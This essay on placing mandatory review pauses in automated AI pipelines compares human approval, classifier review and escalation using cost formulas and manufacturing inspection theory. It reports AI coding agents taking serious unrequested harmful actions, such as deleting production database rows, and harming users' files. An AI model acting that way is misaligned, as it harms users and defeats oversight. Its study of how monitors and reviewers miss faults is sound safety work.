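# Where to place mandatory pauses in automated AI pipelines that act on the world

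## Automated pipelines and the four points where they can be stopped

An automated pipeline is a chain of automated steps that turns a goal into a design, then makes or deploys what was designed. The product, called the artifact, may be a chemical compound, a DNA sequence, a machined part or a change to running software. Factories and laboratories have long automated single steps of this work. Software, often an agent built on a large language model, can now handle the design step as well, so a specification can become a physical object or a live program with few people involved.

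Operators place gates between the stages of these pipelines. At a gate, a reviewer, either a person or an automated checker, examines the artifact before it may go on. A mandatory pause is a gate at which the pipeline cannot continue until an authorised reviewer releases it. Its position matters because some steps are much harder to undo than others. A false sentence from a language model does limited harm, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong instruction sent to laboratory robots can break instruments, use up materials that are hard to replace or put people in danger.

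### A laboratory, a coding agent and a factory line

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results set the next round. In *Autonomous Chemical Experiments*, Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues (2022) described one they were building to find new molecules for organic lasers. The artifact is a candidate molecule made from a stock of 116 purchasable building blocks. Four rounds of joining blocks can produce about a million different molecules. Planning software proposes what to try. A robot in a sealed glovebox weighs out powders, adds solvent and heats the mixture at 65 °C for 16 hours to join two blocks. It then purifies the product and treats it with a strong base for 20 minutes to prepare it for the next block. An instrument connected to the robot separates a sample into its components and identifies them by mass, so the software can check whether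 the reaction made the intended compound. The molecule then goes to an optical bench for measurement, and the results inform the next proposal. Chemists call this the design–make–test–analyse cycle.

The term "self-driving" can overstate how much of a laboratory's work is automated. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) cautions that an agent's involvement does not necessarily mean that machines prepare the samples or run the whole cycle. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (2026) describes how Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States worked through four measurement techniques, doing much of the work by hand, before they had a robotic set-up that could process 768 battery-solvent samples a week.

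The second pipeline makes software. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines without writing any code by hand. One example of an artifact from this pipeline is a single bug fix. From one prompt, the agent reproduces the bug and records a video of the failure. It writes a fix, operates the application to confirm that the fix works, and records a second video. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code. The agent answers comments from human and AI reviewers, repairs the build if it breaks, and merges the change. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and the agent asks for a person's help only when the case needs human judgment.

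Merging puts a fix into the shared code, and users get it later. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company whose near-daily releases pass through six environments. Its release system replaces running copies of the software a few at a time and automatically restores the earlier version if something goes wrong. The company also requires a human reviewer at the merge, alongside two AI review agents.

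The factory example starts with rocket engines designed by Noyron, a program from the Dubai engineering company LEAP 71 that turns performance requirements directly into a geometry that a machine can make. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, two engines went from specification to ignition in under three weeks, with no direct human design input. A German firm printed them in a copper alloy. On the test stand, the conventional engine ran stably at its intended thrust, while the other, which had a central spike, had trouble during start-up and fired only once. Human judgment had entered this pipeline earlier, through the rules in the program. Engineers at the University of Sheffield gave the developers practical feedback on manufacturing while they were writing Noyron, before the test of an earlier engine. The two engines are prototypes,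 and the production line begins only when a manufacturer sets out to make the same part repeatedly.

### The four transitions

The molecule, the bug fix and the engine all cross the same four lines.

After the design stage, the artifact exists only as a description, such as a molecular structure, edited lines of code, or a geometry file. A reviewer can read and reject it before anything outside the computer has changed.

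Before synthesis or build, the pipeline turns the description into instructions for particular machines and materials. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists choosing an experiment and translating that choice into an executable protocol as separate steps, which is why design and build should be separate pause points. An acceptable molecule can come with a recipe that overheats the reactor, and a reviewer who saw only the molecule would miss the problem.

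Before the first real-world run, the artifact has been built but not used. The engine has not fired, and no user has touched the new code. Software teams often keep this first run small with a canary release, which deploys a change to a small share of users or machines before the rest.

Before scale-up, the artifact has worked once, or for a few people, and the next step multiplies it.

| Transition | Self-driving laboratory | Coding agent | Factory line |
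|---|---|---|---|
| After design | Chosen molecule | Proposed change (pull request) | Finished geometry and drawing |
| Before synthesis or build | Robot protocol, with the reagents still in their containers | Merge into the shared code, and build | Production plan, with the machine still idle |
| Before the first real-world run | First use of the compound, for example in a test device | First limited deployment (canary release) | First test of a pre-production part |
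| Before scale-up | Larger batches, or transfer to a plant | Full rollout | Start of series production |

Aerospace manufacturing keeps these stopping points furthest apart. For 3D-printed flight parts, NASA first approves a drawing and a production plan. The manufacturer then makes a pre-production article, which must meet its requirements before any flight parts are made. The industry also has a procedure for this last transition, called first article inspection. According to the International Aerospace Quality Group's *9102 FAQ* (2019), the inspection is meant partly to give assurance that products conform at the start of series production and after later changes. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists development and prototype parts outside the first production run among the exclusions. An engine in series production would therefore need the inspection, but a one-off test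 version of it normally would not.

In software, the first two transitions happen so close together that one pull request review often covers both. Building a program costs little and requires no materials.

Laboratories add a different complication because the artifact changes with each cycle. Seifrid and colleagues describe a campaign in which a robot ran 192 reactions in four days, in batches of eight, with software choosing each batch from earlier results. That makes 24 batches, or about one every four hours, so a mandatory pause before each would have needed a reviewer on call day and night. One way around this is to move the gate from the single experiment to the campaign. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* sets out a design in which the agent chooses its own measurements within limits that people have approved for the whole campaign, while separate laboratory software controls the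 instruments.

### Approval, review and escalation

A gate can work in different ways at the same transition. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build systems around language models, describes three common patterns. With approval before an action, the agent stops before every step that could have consequences and waits for permission. With review after an action, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work continues or becomes final. With escalation, the agent runs alone until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation, sensitive data or low confidence, then stops and asks a person.

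In a long pipeline the first two patterns overlap. An inspector who examines a printed engine is both reviewing the build after the fact and approving the test firing in advance. Which role matters more depends on the step that just finished. A bad print wastes some copper and machine time, but a review after the firing comes too late to prevent an explosion and can only help with the next engine.

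A fixed approval gate stops every artifact, including those that look harmless, whereas an escalation trigger stops only those that its rules or model flag as risky. Many organisations use risk tiers to decide which actions get human review, so a dangerous artifact wrongly placed in a tier without review never reaches a reviewer.

### Hold points and witness points

Construction and nuclear engineers have long had rules for what happens when a reviewer does not turn up. At a hold point, work must stop until someone with authority releases it. At a witness point, the contractor notifies the inspector, but work may go on if the inspector does not come.

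*PC-QA1B Quality Management Requirements* (2025), which sets rules for major projects in South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, treats a client's silence differently at witness points and hold points. The client normally has ten business days to respond to a document such as a design. If it doesn't respond in that time, a witness point lapses and the contractor may proceed, but a hold point remains in force however long the client takes. A client who comments on a witness point in time can stop the work until the contractor has dealt with the objection. A contractor who proceeds without a response does so entirely at its own risk, and the client can later declare the work defective.

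By this standard, much human review of AI agents today is weaker than a witness point. Lopopolo's team lets people look at a pull request, but the agent does not have to notify them or wait for a set period before it merges. Lopopolo defends this by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same practice would be irresponsible in a team with low output. His argument also depends on the setting, an internal beta with staff users and a group of outside testers. Corrections are not cheap for the rocket engine, because each one means printing another engine and perhaps repairing the test stand.

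It also matters who can approve continuing past a pause. Under *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection*, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on storing spent nuclear fuel, work should not proceed past a mandatory hold point without the consent of a designated representative, and inspectors must not be the people who did the work. Nuclear operators can meet the independence requirement by sending a different person. It is much less clear what would meet it when one AI agent reviews another, because both may run on the same model and miss the same errors.

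### Reversibility, exposure and the two kinds of error

Reversibility is how fully and easily an operator can undo a step's effects. A software team can roll a web page back to yesterday's version, but nobody can turn a printed copper engine back into powder.

Exposure is how many people, machines or units a fault can reach at a given stage. Robertson and colleagues report that a slightly misaligned robot once picked up a whole sample plate when it went to collect more liquid. The fault affected one plate, which held at most 384 samples in that set-up. If the same misalignment had been in a program that a company had copied to fifty robots, it would have affected fifty plates before anyone checked.

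A false pass is a faulty or dangerous artifact that a gate lets through. Vercel, a web-infrastructure company, describes one in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, its account of letting an agent approve low-risk changes to its own code. An automated classifier marked a change to the site's redirects as high risk and sent it to a human reviewer, who approved it, and the change caused an incident. Stopping an artifact for review therefore doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch its fault. How often reviewers miss faults varies a good deal with the task.

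A false hold is the opposite error, in which a gate stops a sound artifact. If Vercel's classifier marks a harmless colour change as high risk, the change waits for a review it doesn't need. Vercel tuned the classifier to favour false holds over false passes, reasoning that a false hold leads to one unnecessary review while a false pass exposes users to risky code. At any gate, for a given quality of checking, a stricter threshold lets fewer bad artifacts through but stops more good ones.

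### Firms are changing their minds about human approval

Companies that already use agents disagree about how many of these gates need a person, and their answers changed quickly in 2026. The technology outlet VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether their organisations let some production changes through on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share answering yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The August figure combines 32% that already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk cases, with 24% that were working on it. Over the same period, the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

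The samples are small. August had 140 respondents, but 16% of them worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the headline figure is based on roughly 118. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and these respondents chose to take part. August's respondents were also a separate group from the earlier month's and included more executives with the final say over AI purchases. But the share fell among those executives too, from 88% to 61%, so the change in mix does not explain the drop. An earlier article, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), gave the share as two-thirds across 157 enterprises. If that figure counts every respondent, with or without agents, the comparable figure for August is 47%, a fall of about the same size.

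Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools among respondents rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, as Plumb notes, even while fewer organisations were willing to let such tools release a change by themselves. The surveys do not establish why willingness fell, but one likely reason is that systems had passed tests and then failed in use. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before deployment said that in the past year at least one agent or language-model feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers.

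## How to calculate whether and where a pause is worth its delay

A company that requires approval for every change bears the cost of approval on every artifact but benefits only when the reviewer stops a faulty one. An operator can work out whether a pause is worthwhile by comparing the average cost per artifact with and without it.

### The test for one gate

Suppose a share p of the artifacts reaching a gate have a serious fault. Without the gate, each fault causes an expected loss L, so the average loss per artifact is p·L. The figure for L already allows for the chance that the fault proves harmless or that someone catches it later.

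With the gate, every artifact costs R in review labour and W in waiting. The reviewer catches a share d of the faults, and each of these costs F to deal with on the spot, perhaps by scrapping the design and making another. The faults that the reviewer misses still cost L each. Reviewers also stop a share f of the sound artifacts, and each false hold costs H. The average cost with the gate is therefore:

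R + W + p·[d·F + (1 − d)·L] + (1 − p)·f·H

Subtracting this from p·L gives the gain from the gate. The pause pays when:

p·d·(L − F) > R + W + (1 − p)·f·H

The left side is the loss that the pause avoids, and the right side is the loss that it causes. The left side is large only if faults are present, the reviewer catches them, and dealing with them later would cause much more loss than dealing with them now. If any of these conditions fails, a longer pause doesn't help. For example, d is zero at the design stage for a fault in a robot's recipe, because the recipe doesn't exist yet.

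Suppose one artifact in a hundred has a serious fault (p = 1%). A fault that gets past the gate costs $500,000, and fixing it at the gate costs nothing. Review and waiting together cost $600. Reviewers wrongly hold 5% of sound artifacts, at $2,000 each. These numbers are invented, but the two catch rates come from studies of reviewers and differ widely.

| Per artifact | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 89% |
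|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | $680 | $4,450 |
| Review and waiting | $600 | $600 |
| False holds | $99 | $99 |
| Net gain | −$19 | +$3,751 |

The same pause loses about $19 per artifact with the weak reviewer (13.6% catch rate) and gains about $3,750 with the strong one. It breaks even at a catch rate of 14%. Each extra percentage point is worth $50 per artifact here, so the operator could spend up to that much more on review to gain it. Making a weak review faster helps much less. Even if the $600 delay cost fell to zero, the pause with the weak reviewer would gain only $581 per artifact.

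The catch rate in the formula should be weighted by loss, because a simple count of faults can mislead. Suppose there are ten faults, nine costing $10,000 each and one costing $4.91 million. The average loss is still $500,000. A reviewer who catches only the nine small faults has a 90% catch rate by count but prevents less than 2% of the loss. This error can be avoided by sorting faults into classes by severity, calculating p·d·(L − F) for each class, and adding the results.

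### Several gates and shared blind spots

Suppose the operator has two reviews, one after design and one before the first real-world run, and each catches 80% of faults. If their misses are independent, the pre-run review misses 20% of the 20% that got past the design review, so 4% of faults get through both. But a fault that is hard to see in a drawing may also be hard to see in the finished part, particularly if the same person or the same AI model does both reviews. If the pre-run review misses 70% of the faults that the design review missed, 14% of all faults get through.

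Testing each reviewer separately would not show how many faults both miss. Out of 100 faults, the design reviewer catches 80. The pre-run reviewer also catches 80, made up of 74 that the design reviewer caught and 6 that it missed, so 14 faults get past both. Measuring this overlap requires both reviewers to examine the same faulty artifacts.

Whether the reviews share blind spots can also determine whether the extra gate is worth adding. Suppose the illustrative figures stay the same, except that fixing a fault just before the first run costs $20,000 because the artifact now exists. After the design review, only about 0.2% of artifacts still have a fault. Adding the pre-run review gains about $75 per artifact if the two reviews miss faults independently, but loses about $410 if they share blind spots, because it then catches 30% of the faults that reach it.

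The design review also loses value if the pre-run review is already in place. The pre-run review will probably stop a fault that leaves the design stage, at a cost of $20,000, so the expected loss from such a fault is less than the original $500,000. If the two reviews miss faults independently, the expected loss falls to $116,000 and adding the design review gains about $230 per artifact. If they share blind spots, adding it loses about $250 per artifact, because the pre-run reviewer would have caught 74 of the 80 faults anyway. Either review alone gains more than $3,000 per artifact, so in this case the operator should keep one and spend the savings on improving it or on a second check that looks at different evidence.

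All of this concerns faults that exist at the design stage. The build can add new faults that only the later review could catch, and these would count in favour of that review.

More gates also mean more false holds. If each gate independently stops 5% of sound artifacts by mistake, two gates will stop nearly 10% of them at least once, and four gates will stop more than 18%.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a limit on repeated sampling by similar logic. If the outcomes of repeated attempts have a correlation ρ, averaging any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent attempts. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 for a language model solving school mathematics problems, and the combined value of its attempts levelled off at about 2.2 independent ones. The result applies to estimating a success rate, not to gates, but it is a reason to doubt that ten copies of one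 AI reviewer are worth ten independent reviewers.

### Deming's rule

Manufacturers have used a simpler version of the gate formula for decades. Baudin (2017) finds it in W. Edwards Deming's 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. Under this rule, a manufacturer inspects every item if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defective item through, and inspects none if it is lower.

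The gate formula's condition reduces to p > R/L if the inspector catches every defect, never holds a sound item and causes no delay, and if fixing a defect on the spot costs nothing.

Richter and McClellan (2015), in *Process Approach to Determining Quality Inspection Deployment*, work through an example for spacecraft electronics. An inspector paid $50 an hour spends four hours on a circuit board, so the inspection costs $200. If a bad board gets as far as vibration testing, removing it, repairing it and retesting the whole unit costs about $100,000. The ratio is 0.2%. The plant's defect rate is 0.3%, so it should inspect every board. (The 0.3% counts defects per opportunity for error. A board with several such opportunities has a higher chance of a defect, which strengthens the case for inspection.)

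The answer assumes that the inspector catches every defect. If the inspector catches only a fraction d of them, inspection avoids an average loss of $300 × d per board and costs $200, so on these figures an inspector who misses more than a third of the defects isn't worth paying for.

Another of their examples shows how much depends on the cost of failure. A contractor's staff had connected test cables 47,019 times in a year, with 14 defects, or about one in 3,400. Dropping the inspection made sense because the next stage would reveal a bad connection, and fixing it there was cheap. The change went well, so managers also dropped inspection of the connections on flight hardware, without repeating the analysis. A mistake there forced the team to break off a thermal vacuum test, which runs the hardware in a chamber that simulates space. At one defect in 3,400, inspection is worth doing only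 if a failure costs more than 3,400 times as much as a check. A bad test cable connection is unlikely to cost that much, but a failure is much more likely to once the hardware is sealed in a vacuum chamber.

The basic rule also ignores severity. Richter and McClellan note that fixing a loose fibre on a board costs far less than replacing a chip package, and they suggest weighting defects by seriousness before counting them.

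### Why the best plan is often all or nothing

Deming's rule is to inspect every item if the expected gain from an inspection is positive, and none if it is negative. It never recommends inspecting only some of the items, because the expected gain is the same for each one. Papadakis, a supervisor in quality systems and inspection technology, checked the rule against several manufacturing cases and found that practice had followed it. Where the rule called for 100% inspection, inspecting every item had saved money.

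Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, reached a similar result for production lines with many stages. They varied both where inspections happen and what share of items is inspected to find the plan with the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap. They showed that the best plan inspects either every item or none at each stage.

The same reasoning applies to several gates. With the plan fixed at all gates but one, the total cost changes in a straight line as the share reviewed at the remaining gate goes from 0% to 100%. The cost is therefore lowest at 0% or 100%, so the operator can move that gate to one of them without raising the cost, then do the same for the next gate. With four transitions, this leaves 16 plans to compare. Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem stage by stage, to find the lowest-cost plan without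 trying them all.

Real pipelines differ from a straight line in several ways. Once a queue forms, delay grows faster than the number of reviews, so reviewing some artifacts can be better than reviewing all of them. Some tests also destroy the item being tested. Genta, Galetto and Franceschini (2020), in *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes*, surveyed 66 papers and found that most considered only sampling, which is usually more practical than checking everything.

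If an operator can sort artifacts into risk tiers before review, the all-or-nothing result applies within each tier, so the best plan may be to review every high-risk artifact and none of the low-risk ones.

### Where manufacturers put inspections

Engineers also have rules of thumb for placement. *When to Inspect!*, a short note that applies factory practice to the scoring of tests, lists four from a 1994 review by Tang and Tang. Under these rules, inspections belong after steps that often produce defects, and before steps that are costly, could jam on a defective item, or would hide a defect.

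Each rule changes a term in the gate formula. After an error-prone step, p is high. The gap between L and F is widest before a step that is costly or could jam a machine, because the operator can still avoid the expense. Once a step has hidden a defect, the catch rate falls at every later gate. For example, a bad connection in the flight connectors might show up only during the vacuum test, which is too late.

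Irreversible steps belong on the list for the same reason as costly ones. While a robot's reagents are still in their containers, correcting a mistake only requires editing a file, so F is small. After the reaction, it may be impossible to restore the starting material, and F may be nearly equal to L. A gate placed there can still protect the next stage.

Richter and McClellan recount that older US military standards favoured inspecting as early as possible, before defects became extremely expensive to correct. That is sound advice for faults that already exist. A gate after design has the lowest F of the four, but it can't catch faults introduced during the build. Moving a gate one stage later lets it catch more faults but makes each one more expensive to fix. The best place is often just before a jump in cost, because the reviewer can see everything that has gone wrong so far before the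 large expense.

### The critical horizon

Inspection can also help an operator find out which stage is producing the faults. Emadi proves that if the operator tests only the finished product of a long process, finding that stage can take an impractical number of tests. Earlier work on placement generally assumed that enough final tests would identify it.

The evidence weakens because later stages make units that started out different look more alike. Emadi gives the example of a polishing step that repairs some poor units and spoils some good ones. 85% of the units that enter within specification leave within specification, but so do 20% of those that enter defective. From the overlap between the two sets of results, Emadi calculates that at most 65% of the statistical difference survives the step. The surviving share is the contraction rate, η (eta).

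Let Δ² measure how strongly a fault at one stage shifts the quality of the units leaving it. After k more stages, at most η^k·Δ² of that signal remains. To tell a faulty stage from a sound one, with the two error probabilities adding up to no more than ε, an analyst needs test results from at least (1 − ε)² / (η^k·Δ²) finished units. Solving for k gives the furthest distance at which n results could be enough:

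critical horizon = ln[n·Δ² / (1 − ε)²] / ln(1/η)

The horizon grows only logarithmically with the number of tests. At η = 0.85, doubling the number of tests adds about four stages.

Emadi applies this to a semiconductor wafer that passes through 50 stages, with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 test wafers. The horizon is about 48 stages, just too short to reach from the final test back to the start of the line. Adding one inspection at stage 25 fixes this, because every stage is then within 25 steps of a check. If η were 0.90, the horizon would be over 70 stages and the final test would be enough.

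The shortfall in this example is small, and the operator could make it up by testing about 13,700 wafers instead of 10,000. The stronger argument for the midpoint check, at stage 25, is that it reduces the minimum sample to about 240 wafers. Emadi prices a final test at $10 and an intermediate measurement at $50, so testing would cost roughly $14,000 instead of $137,000. Both sample sizes are lower bounds, and a real study would need somewhat more wafers.

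Emadi proves that if every stage blurs the evidence equally, evenly spaced inspections are best for the worst-placed stage. In a simulated 20-stage process with three inspections, even spacing gave 40–47% lower worst-case error than alternatives such as bunching them near the start or the end. If some stages blur the evidence more than others, the best method is to work forward from the beginning and put each inspection as late as the remaining signal allows. In a 50-step example where the early steps blurred the evidence most, this method put the only inspection at step 16 instead of at the midpoint, step 25.

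Emadi's results apply only to tracing a fault to its stage, not to stopping it. The spacing calculation leaves out how much harm a fault does and when that harm becomes irreversible. Suppose stage 40 of a line releases a pressurised gas. The best place for a single tracing inspection is still stage 25, but the operator needs a gate just before stage 40 to prevent an accident. A tracing inspection doesn't have to stop the line, since an instrument can record a measurement while production continues. Such records are useful for mandatory pauses mainly because they show which stages produce faults, which helps an operator estimate p at each gate.

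### When nobody knows the fault rate

The main objection to this calculation is that there may be no usable value for p. A factory that has made the same bracket for ten years can count its defects, but a pipeline that designs a new molecule in every cycle has no comparable record. Any record it does have may stop applying when the operator replaces the underlying model.

Deming's own work supports the objection. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he argued that a manufacturer can rationally predict the quality and cost of its output only if the process is in statistical control, meaning that its results vary randomly around a steady level. Factories reach that state by finding and removing special causes of trouble one at a time. Papadakis states the same condition for the inspection rule, which assumes continuous monitoring and excludes any batch made while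 the process was out of control.

The same doubt applies to the catch rate. Deming held that measurement, too, must be under control, and reviewers of an unfamiliar kind of design have no settled record of how much they catch.

So an operator can't plug a guessed fault rate into Deming's rule and conclude that a new pipeline needs no inspection. Richter and McClellan's procedure guards against this. For a critical process, the contractor must show that the process is repeatable and that inspection finds its errors before comparing costs to see whether inspection can be cut. Similarly, Baudin says a factory should inspect every arriving unit of a new item, or from a supplier it doesn't trust, until the situation improves. But in several of the cases Papadakis examined, the manufacturer could not control the process well enough, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

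Inspecting everything by default takes a lot of time, though, and doesn't help an operator decide which of the four transitions to guard. The formula can help with that, even with poor numbers.

#### Break-even probabilities

An operator who can't estimate p can work out how high it would have to be for the pause to pay. Rearranging the gate formula gives:

break-even p = (R + W + f·H) / [d·(L − F) + f·H]

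In the illustrative case, the break-even rate is about 0.16%, or one faulty artifact in 640, with the 89% catch rate, and just over 1% with the 13.6% catch rate. The operator only has to judge whether the true fault rate is above or below the break-even rate, which is much easier than estimating it exactly. If the possible loss were $50 million, the break-even rate with the 89% catch rate would fall to about one in 64,000, and few people would claim that a new design pipeline produces faults less often than that.

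This method is less useful when the loss, L, is very large, because almost any pause then passes the test, even one with a reviewer who catches very little. In those cases, the size of the loss needs as much scrutiny as the fault rate.

#### Bounds

A range of estimates can also be enough to decide. Suppose the operator believes p is between 0.1% and 2%, and the catch rate is between 50% and 80%. With the other figures unchanged, the pause loses $450 per artifact at the low end of both ranges and gains about $7,300 at the high end. Someone who wants to limit the worst mistake would keep the pause, since wrongly dropping it could cost about 16 times as much as wrongly keeping it.

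One source for the range is a clean record. If a pipeline has produced n similar artifacts without a serious fault, the true fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below the 0.16% break-even point would take about 1,900 clean artifacts in a row. They would have to resemble the next artifact, and someone would have to check them well enough to know that they were clean.

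Defect rates can also be estimated from the design itself. Genta and colleagues study short production runs, which have too few parts for ordinary statistics. For assembly work, they use the list of operations and the design parameters to predict how many defects each step will cause before any testing. The basic model assumes one type of defect per step and no correlation between steps. It also relies on past experience of similar operations, so it suits a new arrangement of familiar parts better than an entirely new kind of machine.

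Cost figures can also be rough. The survey describes a 2015 model by Azadeh and colleagues that uses ranges for inspection, rework and penalty costs because firms seldom know the exact figures. Richter and McClellan report that many contractors at first say they don't have the numbers for Deming's rule, but can often estimate them from similar processes or past failure investigations. Deming, though, held that no one can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness, and he suspected that a cost-benefit analysis in 1949 would have put Japanese manufacturers off statistical quality control.

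#### Keeping options open

In environmental economics, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land now or later, when building is irreversible and people will learn more over time about the value of leaving the land alone. They showed that a planner who uses today's average estimates and ignores the chance to learn will build too readily. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently found the same effect. Economists call the extra value of waiting "option value", and it exists even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk.

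Suppose a pipeline is about to start a build that is worth $10,000 if the design is sound and loses $500,000 if it is faulty, with a 1% chance of a fault. Going ahead now is worth $4,900 on average. Waiting a week costs $1,000, but a simulation will then show for certain whether the design is faulty, so the operator can cancel a faulty build. Waiting is worth $8,900 on average, so the operator should pause even though going ahead is also profitable.

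If the build is reversible, so that a fault costs only $20,000 to undo, going ahead at once is worth $9,700 and the pause is a mistake, even though the fault rate is the same as in the irreversible case. If the build is irreversible but no simulation is coming, waiting is worth only $3,900, so a pause in which nobody learns anything has no option value.

The formula for a single gate already includes the value of what the reviewer learns during the pause, so adding option value would count it twice. But it leaves out what the operator learns from one review about later artifacts. Checking the first few hundred designs from a new pipeline produces a record that might justify checking fewer later, and without it the operator may never get a usable estimate of p. An early pause can therefore be worthwhile even if it loses a little money on each artifact.

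Waiting can also close off options. A patient may die while a useful drug is on hold, and a competitor may take the market permanently. Option value is a reason to pause only when the next step would close off more than the delay would.

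## How often reviewers catch a dangerous step

The catch rates of 13.6% and 89% in the worked example come from one experiment on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In "auto mode", a language model classifier handles these approvals instead and blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic compared the two arrangements before it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

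### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

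The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Each percentage has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they went on, stopping about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to make the swap, and testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

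The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. If they had expected a dangerous command, they would have looked for one, and the test would have measured their best effort instead of their habits. But a tester who approves a bad command loses nothing, whereas a developer may lose a week's work, so the testers may have been less careful than developers are. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. The 13.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate for hired testers clicking through routine prompts, but a poor one for an engineer about to change her own company's database.

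A catch rate also means little without a false-hold rate, since a checker that blocks everything catches every dangerous step. Anthropic gives no false-hold rate for either side of this test. In a separate test, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions.

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed.

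| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier clearly tended to miss the same commands. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they caught 6. Adding one of these testers after the classifier would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

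### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people reject 3% of requests to approve a single action. This low rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because if one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.5% of commands.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. People probably read plans more closely than commands, because a plan comes once, in plain language, while the user still has the goal in mind. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have just remembered a requirement. Nobody tested users by planting faulty plans among the sound ones, so we can't infer from the rejection rate what share of faulty plans they catch.

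Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, having no prompts in a quarter of them would lower a 13.6% catch rate to about 10%.

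*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (some reports had both problems). The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often review works.

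Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The share among less careful code reviewers was 67%, too close to conclude that the groups differed. Knowing about security incidents didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of one, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. These are self-reports from a sample that was not random, but they are a reason not to assume that a good reviewer of designs will also be a good reviewer of the steps that carry them out.

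#### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

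This comparison uses real work, which the experiment could not, but it is weaker in other ways. It covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, and if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both.

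### Why people miss rare faults

Psychologists have long known that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), reducing the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found the same pattern at much lower frequencies, using data from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

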